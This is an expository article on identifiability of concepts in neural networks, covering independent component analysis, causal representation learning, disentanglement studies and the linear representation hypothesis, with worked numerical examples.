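# Identifiable latent factors, dictionary-learned features and other definitions of a model's concepts

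## Concepts in a network, and what "unique up to" means

Interpretability research studies which quantities a trained neural network computes internally and how they lead to its output. Researchers often report that a network "represents" a concept, meaning, for example, that a language model has some internal quantity for honesty or for whether a noun is singular or plural. But they define "concept" in different ways. Under some definitions, two researchers with the same network and unlimited data must arrive at the same concept, while under others they can arrive at different ones, and more data of the same kind will not settle who is right.

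The difference matters to anyone who wants to edit a model. Squires and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* that when two training runs extract different concepts from the same data, the same edit "to the concept" becomes two different edits to the network.

### Reading and changing activations

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer transforms a list of numbers into a new list, which becomes the input of the next layer. A language model first cuts its text into short pieces called tokens, and each layer then computes one list per token position. An activation vector is the list computed at one layer for one input position. It often has thousands of entries, and one can picture it as a point in a space with that many dimensions, called activation space.

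Squires and Ravikumar note that a single entry typically combines many properties that a person would keep apart. A method therefore has to offer some other mathematical object, the feature, as the concept.

In probing, researchers read a property from activations. They collect activation vectors for many inputs, label the inputs, and train a small classifier (the probe) to predict the label from the vector. Patching and steering change activations while the network runs. In patching, researchers overwrite some activations with ones recorded on another input. In steering, they add a chosen vector to the activations and observe how the output shifts.

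In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the example of refusal, when a model declines a harmful request, to show how much each operation establishes. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations, then refusal is decodable there. The layer may not compute refusal, though, because earlier layers may encode another concept that causes both these activations and the refusal. If overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses, then they influence refusal under the tested conditions. But the researcher may not have found *the* mechanism of refusal, and the effect may disappear when someone uses a new trick to get around refusal.

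Four definitions of a concept compete in this literature, and sentiment can serve as the example for all of them.

- A concept may be a latent factor, an unobserved variable assumed to have generated the data: the reviewer's opinion of a film comes first, and the words of the review come out of it. A feature captures the concept if it recovers that variable.
- The linear representation hypothesis makes the concept a direction, or a linear subspace, of activation space. How far an activation vector extends along the direction gives the strength of the sentiment, and steering means adding more of it.
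- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a few elements of a large learned dictionary, and each element is a candidate concept. For a given review, the code lists the few coefficients in use, perhaps including one for praise.
- A concept may also be a variable in an algorithm that the network implements, such as a procedure that first scores sentiment and then picks a reply. The network has the concept if changing some part of its activations alters the output just as changing the variable alters the algorithm's result, a relation known as causal abstraction.

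### Identifiability

Temperature is a familiar example of "unique up to". Celsius and Fahrenheit give different numbers for almost every temperature but measure the same quantity, because physics determines everyday temperature scales only up to the choice of zero and the size of a degree.

A concept is identifiable, in the same sense, if the evidence and the assumptions determine it except for a stated set of transformations. The model class contains every explanation the researcher is willing to consider. The concept is identifiable up to the stated set if any two explanations in this class that fit the evidence equally well differ only by one of the transformations. Explanations that fit the available evidence equally well form an equivalence class.

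More evidence can split an equivalence class. Joshi and colleagues use the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them, weighing them or picking them up reveals no difference, but a magnet does. In Squires and Ravikumar's formal version, the evidence is the complete distribution of activation vectors, as if from infinite data. They add that the verdict can also depend on which explanation in the class is true.

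The quality of an identifiability result depends on which transformations it leaves open. Suppose three latent factors, sentiment (z₁), formality (z₂) and length (z₃), generated a set of texts. A method returns three features, and the table shows what one of them might be.

| Transformations left open | A feature might equal | What the researcher still knows |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation and scaling | 2z₃ | Each feature tracks one factor; order, unit and sign are arbitrary |
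| Blockwise mixing (z₁ with z₂) | z₁ + 3z₂ | Length stands alone; sentiment and formality come only as a pair |
| Any invertible linear map | z₁ − z₂ + 0.5z₃ | The features jointly contain the factors, as unknown weighted sums |
| Any invertible function | z₁ + z₂³ | Different factor values give different features, and little else |

*Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate identifiability, calls identifiability up to permutation and scaling the strongest form. In its example, the features are 2z₃, −z₁ and 0.5z₂. Someone still has to work out which feature is sentiment and whether increasing it makes the sentiment more positive or more negative, but editing that feature then changes only sentiment. Under blockwise mixing, editing one feature can change both sentiment and formality.

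Blocks can arise because the data never vary the factors one at a time. *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations* (2022) proves that when the perturbations in the data act on blocks of p factors, its method recovers the factors up to reordering, a constant offset and an invertible linear mix within each block.

These sets allow very different amounts of freedom. With 100 latent factors, scaling leaves 100 free parameters, linear mixing inside ten blocks of ten leaves 1,000, and a general linear map leaves 10,000. Invertible functions in general can't be described by a finite number of parameters. Some results don't fit this ranking. For example, a method may recover every factor separately but on a nonlinear scale, so that one feature equals z₁³. The factors aren't mixed, but *Who Guards the Guardians?* warns that a linear correlation between feature and factor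 can mislead in this case.

### Why reconstruction alone does not fix the features

An autoencoder is a network made of an encoder f, which turns the input x into features, and a decoder g, which turns the features back into an approximation of x. Training reduces the difference between x and g(f(x)) and needs no labels, so autoencoders seem to offer a way to find concepts that nobody has listed in advance.

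The trouble is that the features can change while the reconstruction stays put. Take any invertible function a, apply it after the encoder, and apply its inverse before the decoder. For every input,

g(a⁻¹(a(f(x)))) = g(f(x)).

Suppose a text's original features are 3 for sentiment and 1 for formality. The altered encoder outputs their sum and difference, 4 and 2. The altered decoder recovers the original features by computing (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and (4 − 2)/2 = 1, then does what the original decoder did. If the network is flexible enough to compute both versions, they have the same training loss on any dataset, so more data gives no reason to prefer sentiment and formality over their sum and difference.

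*Properties from Mechanisms* (2021) states formally that a standard autoencoder can recover the latent factors only up to any invertible function. According to the paper, if the data are sequences in which the latent factors change by a known rule, the only functions that remain possible are those that give the same result whether applied before or after the rule.

Sparse autoencoders narrow the possible representations differently, by favouring codes with few nonzero coefficients. Replacing two coefficients with their sum and difference turns the code (3, 0) into (3, 3), which uses two dictionary elements where one was enough. Sparsity makes the whole dictionary unique only under further conditions.

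### The intersection theorem

Both remedies restrict something, and Squires and Ravikumar give a general rule for what such a restriction achieves. They treat an explanation of the activation vectors as a distribution of concepts paired with a mixing. The distribution is how often each combination of concept values occurs, and the mixing is the process that turns concept values into activation vectors.

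An alternative explanation replaces the concepts c with transformed concepts τ(c). To produce the same activation vectors, its mixing must first undo τ and then apply the original mixing. The assumptions must allow both the distribution of the transformed concepts and the form of the new mixing. Let T(Q) be the set of transformations that give an allowed distribution, and T(K) the set that give an allowed mixing. Suppose a set G contains every transformation in T(Q) ∩ T(K), as well as the inverse of each of its own members and the composition of any two. Then, by the intersection theorem, the concepts are identifiable up to G.

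The concepts are determined only up to the transformations that satisfy both the restrictions on the concepts' distribution and the restrictions on how the concepts mix. A researcher can therefore reduce the ambiguity by strengthening either set of restrictions.

The theorem requires every allowed concept distribution to spread over the whole concept space. Each allowed mixing must apply a continuous function that maps different concept values to different points, followed by a fixed noise process that keeps different distributions different. Mixing without noise qualifies, as does adding Gaussian noise with a fixed covariance.

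### Two sources turned by 45 degrees

Linear independent component analysis (ICA) is the classic case in which the two tests leave almost no ambiguity. The usual example is a room with two people talking and two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, and the task is to recover the voices without knowing the weights. In symbols, x = As, where s is the vector of sources, A is the unknown mixing matrix and x is the vector of recordings.

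For any invertible matrix T, the sources Ts and the mixing matrix AT⁻¹ produce the same recording as s and A. If linearity is the only assumption, the sources are therefore unique only up to an invertible linear map.

If the sources are independent and have variance one, their covariance matrix is the identity. (The unit variance is a convention, since a louder voice with a smaller weight gives the same recording.) The transformed sources have covariance TTᵀ, which must also be the identity, so T can only be a rotation or a reflection. *σ-PCA* (2023) explains this geometrically by splitting any linear map into a rotation, a scaling along the axes and another rotation. The variances and correlations of the recordings reveal the scaling and the second rotation, but not the first, which acts on the sources.

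The shape of the distribution has to settle that remaining rotation. Take two sources and turn them by 45 degrees:

u = (s₁ − s₂)/√2, v = (s₁ + s₂)/√2.

Whatever the shape, u and v have variance one and zero correlation.

If both sources are Gaussian, their joint density depends only on the distance from the origin, so their scatter plot is a round cloud that looks the same after a rotation. The new variables u and v are again independent Gaussians with variance one, so no analysis of the recordings could detect the rotation.

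Uniform sources, by contrast, become dependent after the turn. If each source is equally likely to take any value between −√3 and √3, a range that gives variance one, the scatter plot fills a square, and the turn stands that square on its corner. When u is 0, v can lie anywhere between about −2.45 and 2.45, but when u is 2, v must lie within about 0.45 of zero. The range of v therefore depends on u, so the turned pair fails the test on distributions. Averages also show the dependence, since the mean of u²v² is 0.4 but would be 1 if u and v were independent.

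Algorithms can exploit this through excess kurtosis, the mean fourth power of a standardised variable minus 3, which is zero for a Gaussian. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) derives the kurtosis of a unit-length combination of unit-variance sources as the sum of the sources' kurtoses, each multiplied by the fourth power of its weight. A uniform source has kurtosis −6/5. At 45 degrees the fourth power of each weight is 1/4, so u and v each have kurtosis −3/5. An algorithm can rotate the axes until the kurtosis is as far from zero as possible, at which point it has found a source. With Gaussian sources the kurtosis is zero at every angle, so this search cannot find them. Forré stresses that identifiability needs only a non-Gaussian shape. For example, one particular three-valued variable has zero kurtosis, so this search cannot find it, but it is still recoverable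 in principle.

For any number of sources, Squires and Ravikumar rely on a theorem by Darmois. If two weighted sums of independent variables are independent, then every variable that enters both sums is Gaussian. A rotation that does more than reorder the sources or flip their signs puts at least two of them into more than one output each. The outputs can then be independent only if those sources are Gaussian, so assuming at most one Gaussian source rules out such a rotation.

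The signs of the sources are ambiguous as well as their order, although Squires and Ravikumar mention only relabelling. −s₁ has the same variance as s₁ and is just as independent and non-Gaussian, and flipping the sign of the matching column of the mixing matrix cancels the change. The signs therefore remain undetermined unless the assumed form of the sources excludes a flip, for instance because each source has a long tail in a known direction. With the two uniform sources, eight transformations remain (two orders times four choices of sign), and these are the symmetries of the square. Forré lists signs explicitly, and the classical theory in that work also covers bounded sources like these, whereas Squires and Ravikumar assume sources that can take any real value.

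The example also shows that identifiability can depend on the actual sources. Suppose a researcher allows Gaussian sources in the model class, but the actual sources are uniform. By Darmois's theorem, rotating them makes them dependent unless the rotation only reorders them or flips their signs, so the researcher can still recover them up to order and sign. If the actual sources had been Gaussian, the researcher could not have done so under the same assumptions.

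Gaussian sources can sometimes be identified by restricting the mixing instead. Ng, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *On the Identifiability of Sparse ICA without Assuming Non-Gaussianity*, make assumptions about which sources feed into which observed variables, and then identify the sources from variances and correlations alone. *σ-PCA* notes a simpler case, where the mixing is only a rotation and the sources have different variances. The round cloud then becomes an ellipse, and its axes identify the sources. If the mixing is nonlinear, independence alone gives no meaningful guarantee.

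### Agreement between runs and recovery of a true factor

The discussion so far has assumed that the true explanation belongs to the model class. No one can guarantee this for a real network, and Squires and Ravikumar leave open what happens when it fails. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, separate two properties that much of the literature conflates.

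Statistical identifiability means that any two training runs that reach the minimum of the loss yield the same features, up to a permitted transformation and an error of at most ε. Structural identifiability means that every such run yields features that match a particular latent factor of the process that generated the data, again up to a transformation and an error. Structural identifiability also implies agreement between runs, because two results that match the same factor must roughly match each other.

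The converse fails, as Nelson and colleagues show with ordinary linear regression on a curved relation. As a numerical illustration, suppose the true relation is y = x², with x spread evenly between 0 and 1. Given enough data, everyone who fits a straight line by least squares gets y = x − 1/6, the line closest to the true curve. The result is reproducible but wrong, since it gives −1/6 at x = 0, where the true value is 0.

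Features can go wrong in the same way. Joshi and colleagues discuss a method that learns from pairs of samples that differ in some concepts, and that provably identifies whatever varied, up to permutation and scaling. If sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method identifies a blend of the two. Retraining on the same pairs would produce the same blend, which would wrongly seem to confirm the result.

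Researchers can at least measure how closely two models agree. An earlier theorem by Roeder and co-authors implies that language models trained perfectly on infinite data share their penultimate-layer activations up to an invertible linear map, if their outputs are sufficiently varied. Nelson and colleagues compared two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and measured the average mismatch as a fraction of the diameter of the representation space. The mismatch was 0.219 when they allowed only a permutation, 0.150 with rotations and a common scale, and 0.131 with any linear map. Part of this drop is automatic because a larger set of transformations always fits at least as well, so a report that two models "agree" means little unless we know which transformations were allowed. Independent component analysis, which did not use the matching between the two copies,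 reached 0.202, about a quarter of the way from the permutation figure to the rotation figure.

Measuring recovery requires data whose true factors are known. Nelson and colleagues used four such image datasets to score how far each feature encodes only one true factor, with 1 as the ideal. A plain autoencoder averaged 0.39. Applying independent component analysis to its features raised the average to 0.65, slightly above the specialised methods they tested but still well below 1.

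For a language model's activations, there is no known set of true concepts to check against. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore say that recovery of the true concepts is impossible to evaluate without access to them, and test whether runs agree, which is a prerequisite for recovery. If a sparse autoencoder's dictionary changes substantially from one training run to the next, the resulting dictionaries cannot all be the true one.

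## Concepts as latent causes of the data

Under the first of the four definitions, a concept is a latent factor, such as the opinion behind a film review. The field of causal representation learning studies when researchers can recover such factors. By its standard, a method has found a factor only if a theorem shows that the factor is identifiable.

The definition gives a correct set of concepts that doesn't depend on any network or training run. These concepts can also be used to predict what happens when something changes, which correlation can't do. For example, open umbrellas are a good sign of rain, but closing them doesn't stop the rain.

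### The programme

Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, set out the field's agenda. They note that most research on causality starts from variables that somebody has already chosen, such as smoking and heart disease. A photograph arrives as pixels, and no one has listed its causes. They therefore model an observation as

x = g(c₁, …, cₙ),

where the cs are latent factors and g is an unknown nonlinear mixing. The factors may influence one another. A causal graph records which factor depends on which, and each factor follows from its direct causes plus some noise of its own.

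Two assumptions make the problem look tractable. The first is that each factor has its own mechanism, the rule by which its direct causes produce it, and that altering one mechanism doesn't change the others. The second, which Schölkopf and colleagues call the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, is that small changes in the world should then alter only a few mechanisms. In their illustration, a finger moves and a cube falls, which changes only two factors, the positions of the finger and the cube, but a great many pixels. If only the lighting changes, every pixel may change. Because these changes look small only in the right variables, a method can search for variables that make changes look small.

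The factors need not be statistically independent. Forks and knives often appear together in pictures, but we would still want a separate variable for each. This approach is therefore broader than independent component analysis, which assumes that the sources are independent.

*Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) separates two tasks that the programme combines: recovering the factors and recovering the graph. Someone could know two correlated factors exactly and still not know which causes which, because p(c₁)p(c₂|c₁) and p(c₂)p(c₁|c₂) are the same distribution. The factors matter more than the graph for defining a concept, though some of the methods below recover both together.

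### Why independence fails when the mixing is nonlinear

Independent, non-Gaussian sources can be recovered up to order and scale if the mixing is linear, but not if it can be any smooth invertible function. In 1952 Darmois published a construction that rules out the general nonlinear case, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised it slightly in 1999 (recounted in Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023, *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*).

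The recipe is short. Keep the first observed variable, x₁. Replace the second by its percentile among all cases with the same x₁:

y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).

Within each group of cases that share a value of x₁, the percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so y₂ is independent of x₁. This holds for any x₁, including a blend of the real sources.

Suppose sentiment c₁ and formality c₂ are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and that we observe x₁ = c₁ + c₂ and x₂ = c₂. To put x₁ on the same scale as the sources, let y₁ be its percentile among all texts. Let y₂ be the text's formality percentile among texts with the same x₁. A text with c₁ = 0.2 and c₂ = 0.6 has x₁ = 0.8. The sum is below 0.8 in 32% of texts, so y₁ = 0.32. Among texts whose sum is 0.8, formality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.8, so y₂ = 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Raising sentiment alone to 0.4 changes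 both values, to y₁ = 0.50 and y₂ = 0.60.

Even so, y₁ and y₂ are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, like sentiment and formality. No amount of data on x₁ and x₂ can distinguish the two pairs. The mixing in this example is linear, and a researcher who assumed linear mixing would have recovered the two sources. Once the researcher allows nonlinear mixing, the sources can no longer be recovered from the data, whatever the true mixing is.

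Knowing the shape of the sources' distribution does not help either. In the linear case, rotating two uniform sources by 45 degrees stood their square on its corner, which made the rotation detectable. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, describe a nonlinear map that avoids this. It stretches each source until it is Gaussian, rotates the resulting round cloud, then undoes the stretching. The map is F⁻¹ ∘ Φ ∘ R ∘ Φ⁻¹ ∘ F, where F turns each source into its percentile, Φ⁻¹ turns percentiles into Gaussian values and R is the rotation. The result is the same evenly filled square, but with its points rearranged and the sources mixed.

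Gresele and colleagues add that Darmois's construction yields independent outputs even when the true sources are dependent. So if a flexible method returns independent features, their independence is not evidence that they caused the data.

### Twelve thousand models

For some years, many researchers worked as if the problem were milder in practice. They trained variational autoencoders, which encode each input as a probability distribution over features. Training penalizes these distributions for differing from a simple reference distribution, and variants of the penalty pushed the features towards independence. The researchers were aiming for "disentanglement", in which a change in one true factor changes only one feature.

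Locatello, Bauer and colleagues examined this approach with a proof and experiments in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). Their theorem shows that, for any two or more independent factors c with a density, infinitely many invertible maps f give f(c) exactly the same distribution as c while making every component of f(c) depend on every component of c almost everywhere. A representation that is disentangled with respect to c is therefore entangled with respect to f(c), and the observations fit both sets of factors. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that this holds even with infinite data.

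The theorem concerns arbitrary data, so a training procedure might still happen to favour the solution people want. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 models, using six methods, seven image datasets with known factors, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, and scored each model on six measures of disentanglement.

The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A run with a good seed and a bad penalty strength often scored higher than one with a bad seed and a good penalty strength.

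The researchers also found no reliable way to pick out, without labels, the runs that had disentangled well by chance. Reconstruction error and the other label-free scores they tried showed no clear relation to disentanglement. They also tried choosing settings on a labelled dataset and reusing them. Settings chosen with one seed did at least as well as a random choice in 80.7% of trials when the dataset and the measure stayed the same, but in only 59.3% when the dataset changed and 54.9% when both the dataset and the measure changed.

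These were small image models with ten features each, and Locatello and colleagues fixed the penalty strengths in advance, so a particular method might do better with other settings. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), reached the same conclusions with over 14,000 models and eight datasets. I think the experiment is good evidence against relying on a penalty and a good seed, and that the theorem explains why no cleverer penalty of the same kind can guarantee success on all data. Later work has mostly looked for richer data or restrictions on the mixing.

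### An observed variable that shifts the factors

Suppose the researcher also sees a label u for each observation, such as the source of a text. The factors are independent within each source, but their distributions differ between sources. For example, opinions vary much more among film reviews than among court rulings. The mixing g is the same for every source.

Khemakhem and co-authors proved the strongest results of this kind in 2020, and Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch a simpler proof. The log density of x within one source is a sum of terms for the factors plus a term for how much g stretches space at that point. The unknown stretching is what gives nonlinear mixing its freedom, but it is the same for every source. Subtracting the log density in a reference source makes it vanish. For two Gaussian factors with mean zero whose variances differ between sources, what remains is

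log p_u(x) − log p₀(x) = α_u c₁² + β_u c₂² + constant.

The data determine the left-hand side. Any rival explanation must reproduce it with its own squared factors and its own coefficients. If there are as many further sources as factors, and the coefficients vary enough between them, one can solve these equations, and the rival's squared factors turn out to be a linear mix of the true ones, apart from a constant. Linear independent component analysis can then undo the mix, provided the factors are also independent over the whole dataset. (The general proof by Khemakhem and co-authors doesn't need this last condition.)

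Each feature then captures a single factor, but only as some function of that factor, here its square. A feature equal to squared sentiment is high for both very positive and very negative reviews and low for lukewarm ones. Increasing this feature to get more praise could produce more anger instead.

Time can play a similar role. If each factor is a time series that depends on its own past, the factors must be independent at every time lag, which gives many more constraints than independence at a single moment. Hyvärinen and colleagues report proofs that such factors can be recovered up to the order of the factors and a monotonic rescaling of each, so the ranking of each factor's values is either preserved or reversed.

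### Interventions on the factors

An intervention changes the mechanism of one factor and leaves the others unchanged. A perfect intervention also cuts the factor off from its usual causes. Biologists can do something close to this with CRISPR, which lets them switch a chosen gene off or on in some cells and compare them with untreated ones.

Squires and co-authors analysed linear mixing in 2023, and Moran and Aragam explain the idea through precision matrices, which are inverses of covariance matrices. A small case shows how it works. Let c₁ be noise with variance one, and let c₂ equal c₁ plus further noise with variance one. The precision matrix then corresponds to the expression

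c₁² + (c₂ − c₁)².

An intervention on c₁ that halves its variance changes the expression to 2c₁² + (c₂ − c₁)². The difference from the original is c₁², the square of a single factor. With linear mixing, c₁ is a weighted sum of the observed variables, so the researcher can recover its weights from this difference, up to sign and scale. A perfect intervention on c₂ instead gives c₁² + c₂², which differs from the original by 2c₁c₂ − c₁². This is not a multiple of any single square. The researcher can therefore tell that the first intervention was on a factor with no causes among the others, and can work down the graph from there.

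With one perfect intervention on every factor, the graph is identifiable. Squires and co-authors also proved that, in general, no method can recover the graph from fewer interventions, even when the mixing is linear. Buchholz and co-authors extended the identifiability result to nonlinear mixing and recovered each factor separately, still with linear relations between the factors and with Gaussian noise. If the interventions are imperfect, so that a factor still depends on its causes, it may only be possible to recover which factors are upstream of which.

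Other results do not assume linear relations. Von Kügelgen and co-authors (2023) and Varici and co-authors (2024) required two different perfect interventions on each factor. In both resulting datasets, the factor no longer depends on its causes, and all the other mechanisms are the same. Dividing the density of x in the first dataset by its density in the second cancels everything except a function of that one factor. The factors are then determined except for their order and a separate invertible rescaling of each. Of the two results, only the one by von Kügelgen and co-authors requires knowing which two datasets come from interventions on the same factor.

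These guarantees are strong but require a lot of data. A system with 1,000 factors needs 1,000 well-targeted interventions in the linear case and 2,000 in the general case.

### Sparse change and paired views

In 2022, Lachapelle and co-authors proved a theorem based on the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, and *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) extends it. The data form a sequence, perhaps with a record of actions, and each action or past factor affects only a few of the present factors. The method learns the factors together with a graph of these influences, favoring graphs with fewer arrows.

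Suppose a robot has one lever that moves its arm and another that moves its head. The graph from levers to variables has two arrows if the variables are arm and head positions, but four if they are the sum and difference of those positions, because each lever then changes both variables. Preferring fewer arrows therefore rules out the sum and difference. If both levers moved both parts, there would be four arrows either way, and sparsity would not favour arm and head positions. Factors can be recovered up to order and individual rescaling when the pattern of influences is varied enough; otherwise, some stay mixed. For the same reason, in the earlier result, perturbations that always affect p factors together leave the factors mixed in blocks of size p.

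Learning from paired views requires less of the data. Each example consists of two observations that share some factors and differ in others, such as a photograph and a recoloured copy, or a sentence and its translation. Von Kügelgen and co-authors studied this setting in 2021. A method that extracts whatever agrees between the two views can identify the shared factors, say topic and sentiment, but only as a block. It can't separate them, because any invertible function of the two would agree across the views just as well.

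The block can be split under stronger assumptions. Gresele and colleagues point to results for independent sources and a second, noisy view. These resemble the results for an auxiliary variable, with the second view taking the place of the label u.

### Restricting the mixing instead

The intersection theorem of Squires and Ravikumar lets a researcher constrain the mixing rather than the factors. Gresele and colleagues do this in independent mechanism analysis by assuming that the sources influence the observation in directions at right angles to each other. For microphones recording several conversations at a party, this would mean that nobody has arranged the speakers' positions to suit one another or the microphones. The assumption rules out many of the known counterexamples, including a large class of Darmois solutions, but this does not prove that the true sources are the only remaining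 solution.

If the constraints on the mixing are too tight, the problem is no longer nonlinear. Hyvärinen and colleagues derive from a classical theorem that if the influences are at right angles to each other and all have strength one everywhere, the mixing must be a rotation or reflection plus a shift.

In 2022, Kivva and co-authors found a more usable combination of assumptions. They assumed that the factors form distinct Gaussian clusters and that the mixing is piecewise linear, as in many neural networks. Under these assumptions, the factors can be recovered up to order, scale and shift without labels or interventions. Moran and Aragam also describe results that rely on "anchor features", observed variables that each depend on only one factor, such as a gene that responds to a single biological process. Anchors identify the factors because, if two factors were blended, no observed variable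 would depend on just one of them.

### Identifying only the chosen concepts

Most of these theorems are about recovering every factor, including those of no interest. *Identifying General Mechanism Shifts in Linear Causal Representations* (2024) calls full recovery overly restrictive or even infeasible when the goal is only to learn which factors changed between settings, and tries to identify only those factors.

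Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, set a weaker goal in another way. They assume some representation z with x = f(z), where f is differentiable and maps different points to different observations, but they do not assume that z is the true mechanism behind the data. A concept is a linear map A, and an observation has the concept at level b if Az = b. The points that satisfy this equation form an affine subspace, which is a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface that needn't pass through the origin. An atomic concept has a single direction a, and its level is ⟨a, z⟩, a weighted sum of z's coordinates. For redness, all the slightly red objects lie on one flat surface and all the dark red objects lie on a parallel one.

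The evidence consists of an unfiltered dataset and several filtered ones. To build a filtered dataset, someone selects observations that appear to have a concept at a given level, with Gaussian error in the judgement. Take one concept, with level t = ⟨a, z⟩, and two datasets filtered at levels 1 and 3. The logarithm of the ratio between their densities is

log p₃(z) − log p₁(z) = 2t/σ² + constant,

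where σ² is the variance of the error. The squared terms in the two Gaussians cancel, and so does the unknown distribution of z. A classifier that learns to tell the two datasets apart has therefore learned t on a linear scale, even if t is a very complicated function of the pixels or words.

The theorem extends this to n linearly independent atomic concepts. The filtered datasets must be varied enough that some weighted combination of them cancels all the squared terms and keeps all the linear ones. For every ordered pair of concepts, at least one dataset must also filter on the first concept but not the second. The concepts are then identifiable up to order, scale and a constant shift.

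This takes at least n + 2 environments (the unfiltered dataset and n + 1 filtered ones), and that number is typically sufficient. For sentiment and formality, four would be enough: unfiltered reviews, reviews filtered for sentiment, reviews filtered for formality, and reviews filtered for both at other levels. Adapting the auxiliary-variable proof would require 2n + 1. More importantly, the number doesn't depend on the dimension of z. Rajendran and colleagues give the example of a system with 1,000 latent dimensions, where recovering five concepts takes about seven datasets and full recovery would take about 1,000.

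They tested the theory on synthetic data with two to four concepts and three to eight latent dimensions. The average correlation between recovered and true concepts was between 0.86 and 0.98. This checks that the method works at a very small scale when its assumptions hold. They also applied the idea to a language model's activations, where the theorem's assumptions are harder to defend.

The drawback is that people have to choose the concepts and filter the data. If the annotators who select "positive" reviews also respond to informal writing, the concept guaranteed by the theorem will be a blend of sentiment and informality.

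### How much the theorems settle

One objection is that nobody can check the assumptions on real data. Some of them could be false without changing the observations. Squires and Ravikumar give an example involving noise, adapted here to film reviews. Half of all reviews are warm and half are cool. Perhaps half of the viewers liked the film and everyone wrote what they thought. Or perhaps three quarters liked it, a third of those wrote cool reviews anyway, and everyone who disliked it wrote a cool one. Both cases produce the same data, but in the second case half of the cool reviews come from people who liked the film. Squires and Ravikumar avoid this problem in their theorem by fixing the noise in advance, which a researcher can't always justify.

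Defenders can reply that every method rests on assumptions, and that these theorems at least make theirs explicit. I think this is right, but the reply is strongest when somebody controls the experiment. A biologist who edits one gene knows that an intervention took place and what its target was, although the edit may still disturb several latent processes at once. The reply is weakest for text scraped from the internet, where nobody set the interventions and the researcher decides afterwards what to label an "environment".

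A further difficulty is that the assumptions may be only approximately true. Moran and Aragam report that Jiang and Aragam found a set of assumptions for recovering the graph in which dropping any one allows counterexamples. Such results show when recovery fails, but not how badly it fails if an assumption is slightly wrong. As of January 2026, Moran and Aragam list robustness to wrong assumptions and error rates for finite data among the underexplored problems. They also note that there is no general framework for estimation and that training is sensitive to modelling choices, so the theory is much less developed for finite datasets than for unlimited data.

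A more technical objection is that most of these theorems require the mixing to be invertible, and a continuous invertible function can't map 10,000 freely varying factors to 4,000 numbers. This is rarely a problem for raw images, which usually have far more pixels than factors, but it is a serious one if x is an activation vector, because many researchers believe that a layer stores more concepts than it has dimensions. Moran and Aragam name this case as an important open area for causal representation learning. A partial solution exists if only a few concepts are active at once. Squires and Ravikumar show that their 2026 framework covers a classical uniqueness theorem for more concepts than dimensions, but that theorem requires linear mixing and strict sparsity.

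The most serious objection is that there may be no true factors to find. The same scene can be described as a car, as a body and four wheels, or as a few thousand parts, and each description supports sensible causal claims. Schölkopf and colleagues largely accept this, writing that it may often be unreasonable to expect full recovery of the factors, and that the available shifts and interventions determine which variables a method can extract and how finely. For example, the car is one variable if every intervention moves the whole car, but several if an intervention removes a wheel.

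On this reading the definition is still precise, but a concept exists relative to a set of possible changes, so two researchers who can make different changes may correctly arrive at different concepts. Rajendran and colleagues go further and drop the claim that the latent variables are the true ones, but they keep a uniqueness theorem for the concepts that people select.

Neither answer ensures that a recovered factor means anything to a person. Moran and Aragam point out that the factors from principal component analysis are well defined but often have no clear interpretation. Even a familiar word can refer to several variables. "Size", for example, may mean the size of an object, a file or a population. Researchers still need labels or other outside information to connect a factor to a word.

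## Concepts as directions in activation space

The linear representation hypothesis is that a network encodes concepts as directions or linear subspaces of its activation space. This is a claim about the network alone, whereas latent factors belong to the process that generated the data.

Much of the appeal of treating concepts as directions is that directions are easy to find and use. A researcher can find a candidate direction for sentiment by subtracting the average activation vector of negative film reviews from that of positive ones, without intervening on whatever made the reviewers like or dislike the films. The researcher can then estimate a new review's sentiment by taking the dot product of its activation vector and the direction (the sum of the products of matching entries), and steer the model by adding the direction to its activations.

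Many findings over the years also fit the hypothesis. In 2013, Mikolov and co-authors studied word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word, and found that "queen" minus "king" is roughly parallel to "woman" minus "man". According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), Marks and Tegmark found a "truth direction" in language models that lets a simple linear probe separate true from false statements across many topics.

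These findings don't all support the same claim. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three meanings of "linear": that the differences between paired words share a direction, that a linear probe can measure the concept, or that adding a vector changes the concept and nothing else. They then ask when the three coincide.

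### Measuring and steering

A language model turns the text so far into a final activation vector h. It also stores an output vector u for every token in its vocabulary. The dot product h·u is the token's logit, or score, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(h·u).

Park and colleagues define a concept as anything that can change while everything else stays the same. They specify a concept with pairs of words, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman" for gender. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Gender and English-versus-French are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't be changed from English into both French and Russian at once.

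The concept has a measuring direction w if the differences between output vectors are all positive multiples of w. The log of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is the difference between their logits, so

log [P(queen)/P(king)] = h·(u_queen − u_king) = α h·w.

The positive number α depends on the word pair, but w does not. One dot product therefore measures gender for every pair.

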